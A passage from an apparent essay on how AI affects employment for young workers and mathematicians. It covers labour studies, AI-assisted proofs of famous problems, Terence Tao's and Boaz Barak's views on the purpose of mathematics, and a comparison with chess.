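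The study compared workers at the same firms, so a company that was doing badly overall would not produce this result. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them rather than to help them with those tasks. This is good evidence that something changed for young workers in these jobs, but weaker evidence that AI caused it. Technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic and interest rates rose sharply in 2022, which could explain some of the decline, although it also appeared outside technology. The decline began when few employers had adopted AI. The workers in the study were young, but not all of them were graduates.

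Other studies have found little effect. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of about 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records of their pay and hours. Two years after the release of ChatGPT, using AI had not changed the workers' pay or hours by more than about 1%. But the study covered people who already had jobs, so it could miss a fall in the hiring of beginners. Fairlie and Wu found no significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026. Chalkbeat also concludes that most of the data do not support the claim that AI has already ruined young graduates' prospects.

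These findings can all be true. Suppose a quarter of young workers are in the most exposed occupations and 13% of those jobs disappear. That affects about 3% of young workers. If four out of five of those affected find other work, unemployment rises by less than one percentage point, which a survey could easily miss.

AI could also help beginners most and still reduce the number of beginners employers want. If customer service agents become 14% more productive, a company with the same number of calls needs about 12% fewer agents.

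A fall in junior hiring could eventually reduce the number of experts. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that as AI does more work, checking it becomes the scarce human skill. But people learn to check by doing routine work early in their careers, which companies automate first. They call this the "Missing Junior Loop". Their paper is theoretical, and AI may also provide new ways to practise. Still, a shortage of experts would be serious even for people who study without wanting a career, because they too need experts to tell them whether their work is right.

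### What is left for mathematicians

Mathematics is the clearest example of what happens to demand when AI does advanced academic work, because AI has gone furthest there. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. About 10,000 AI agents found the solution in 88 hours, according to "Why would you ruin your career?" (Live Science, September 2026). In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. He found it with Claude, Anthropic's AI, according to "An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem" (Understanding AI, November 2026).

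Forecasts about what people would still do better than AI have quickly become outdated. In April 2026, seven months before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, Tao compared AI models in Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* to jumping robots that could clear a six-foot wall but were nowhere near the Mount Everests of mathematics.

By July, Tao had moved on to a different question. He asked the International Congress of Mathematicians to assume that AI would soon do a reasonable share of mathematical work, and to think about what mathematics is for. Simons Foundation's *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math* (2026) describes the stages he set out for solving a problem:

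1. Someone finds a proof.
2. Someone checks it.
3. People explain it well enough for others to understand.
4. Other mathematicians accept it as worth using.
5. It reaches the textbooks, where engineers and physicists can find it.

AI is already good at finding and checking proofs. Tao thinks the other stages of mathematical work still need people, because a computer can confirm a 100,000-line proof that nobody understands. He wants mathematicians, rather than companies, to decide where to use AI.

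Mathematicians may not remain the ones who explain new results. The raw version of Price's proof was badly written, which supports Tao's view. But AI systems are getting better at writing, and the Harvard computer scientist Boaz Barak, in the Windows on Theory essay, expects them to explain their own discoveries in ways people can understand. If Barak is right, mathematicians will explain new results only for readers who prefer a human guide.

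Barak sees other reasons to keep human mathematicians. He argues that education will matter at least as much as before, because people have to understand the world to stay in control of powerful AI. Curiosity-driven research has also produced useful results that nobody predicted. In 1940 the mathematician G. H. Hardy wrote that number theory had no warlike use, and it later became the basis of modern cryptography. Barak therefore thinks handing such research entirely to machines would be unwise, since it could take decades to find out whether that had been a mistake.

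These are good reasons for a society to pay some mathematicians, but not very many. If education is the main purpose, countries would need teachers and a well-informed public more than they would need many people proving new theorems.

Some mathematicians want to protect human mathematical work from AI. Barak quotes one, Weinreich, who calls for "total opposition to artificial mathematics". Weinreich wants departments to restrict students' use of AI, reserve some posts for people who avoid it, and give more credit to papers written without it. Such rules could keep jobs open as long as universities were willing to pay for those jobs. Barak objects that anyone who cares about applications can't ignore what AI discovers, and that it is unclear whether an "AI-free" paper could cite a result that AI had proved. It would also be hard to tell whether an author had secretly asked an AI for the main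 idea.

Weinreich's proposal makes more sense if mathematics is partly an art. Akshay Venkatesh, also a Fields medalist, told Quanta Magazine that there are infinitely many ways to formulate any piece of mathematics and that human values guide the choice. People might value a human proof as they value a hand-painted picture. But universities have mostly paid mathematicians for teaching and for results that science can use, and few people can follow modern proofs well enough to enjoy them.

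Training is a more immediate concern. Joel David Hamkins, a mathematician at Notre Dame, no longer sets much homework, because students hand in so much work written by AI. Tao worries that students who can get instant answers won't build their "mental muscles". If Tao is right, AI could let more people take part in mathematics for now while fewer learn to do it well.

### The comparison with chess

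Optimists often point to chess. IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and a phone program can now beat any human player. But chess still thrives, as Tao noted in The Decoder's *Renowned mathematician Terence Tao envisions AI-powered "industrial-scale mathematics"*, and players use the programs to study the game.

The number of chess players supports the optimists. Chess.com, the largest chess website, passed 100 million registered accounts in 2022 and 200 million in 2025. Some people have several accounts and many rarely play, so the number of active players is much smaller. Much of the growth came from the pandemic and a popular television series. But the figures show that people don't stop enjoying a difficult activity because a machine does it better.

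Far fewer people make a living from chess. Only about 2,000 players have ever earned the title of grandmaster, the highest in the game. The 2024 world championship match had a prize fund of $2.5 million for two players, but most grandmasters can't live on prize money and have to teach, write or make videos. Most also needed other income before computers became strong, so machines did not cause this. Chess shows how few players an audience can support when their moves have no other use.

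Chess professionals earn money because spectators want to watch people compete, even though machines play better. Research is different, because a company that wants a new medicine does not care whether a person discovered it. A few star mathematicians could perhaps live on prizes and public lectures, but audiences could not support anything close to the roughly 12 million researchers now employed worldwide.

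Chess is an imperfect guide even to unpaid participation. Even if each of the 200 million accounts belonged to a different person, the players would make up only about 2.4% of the world's population, although a child can learn the rules in an afternoon. Mathematical research takes years of preparation, so it would probably attract fewer people.

Chess players also never run out of new games, whereas only one person or machine can be the first to prove a theorem. This matters a great deal to some mathematicians. Noga Alon of Princeton, who has solved dozens of Erdős problems, told Quanta Magazine that he has stopped working on them because "there is no point anymore". Van Doorn, the customer service worker, disagrees. He admits that AI is now much better at mathematics than he is, but he enjoys making its proofs shorter and clearer. He compares himself to someone who plays the piano although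 a machine could play it better.
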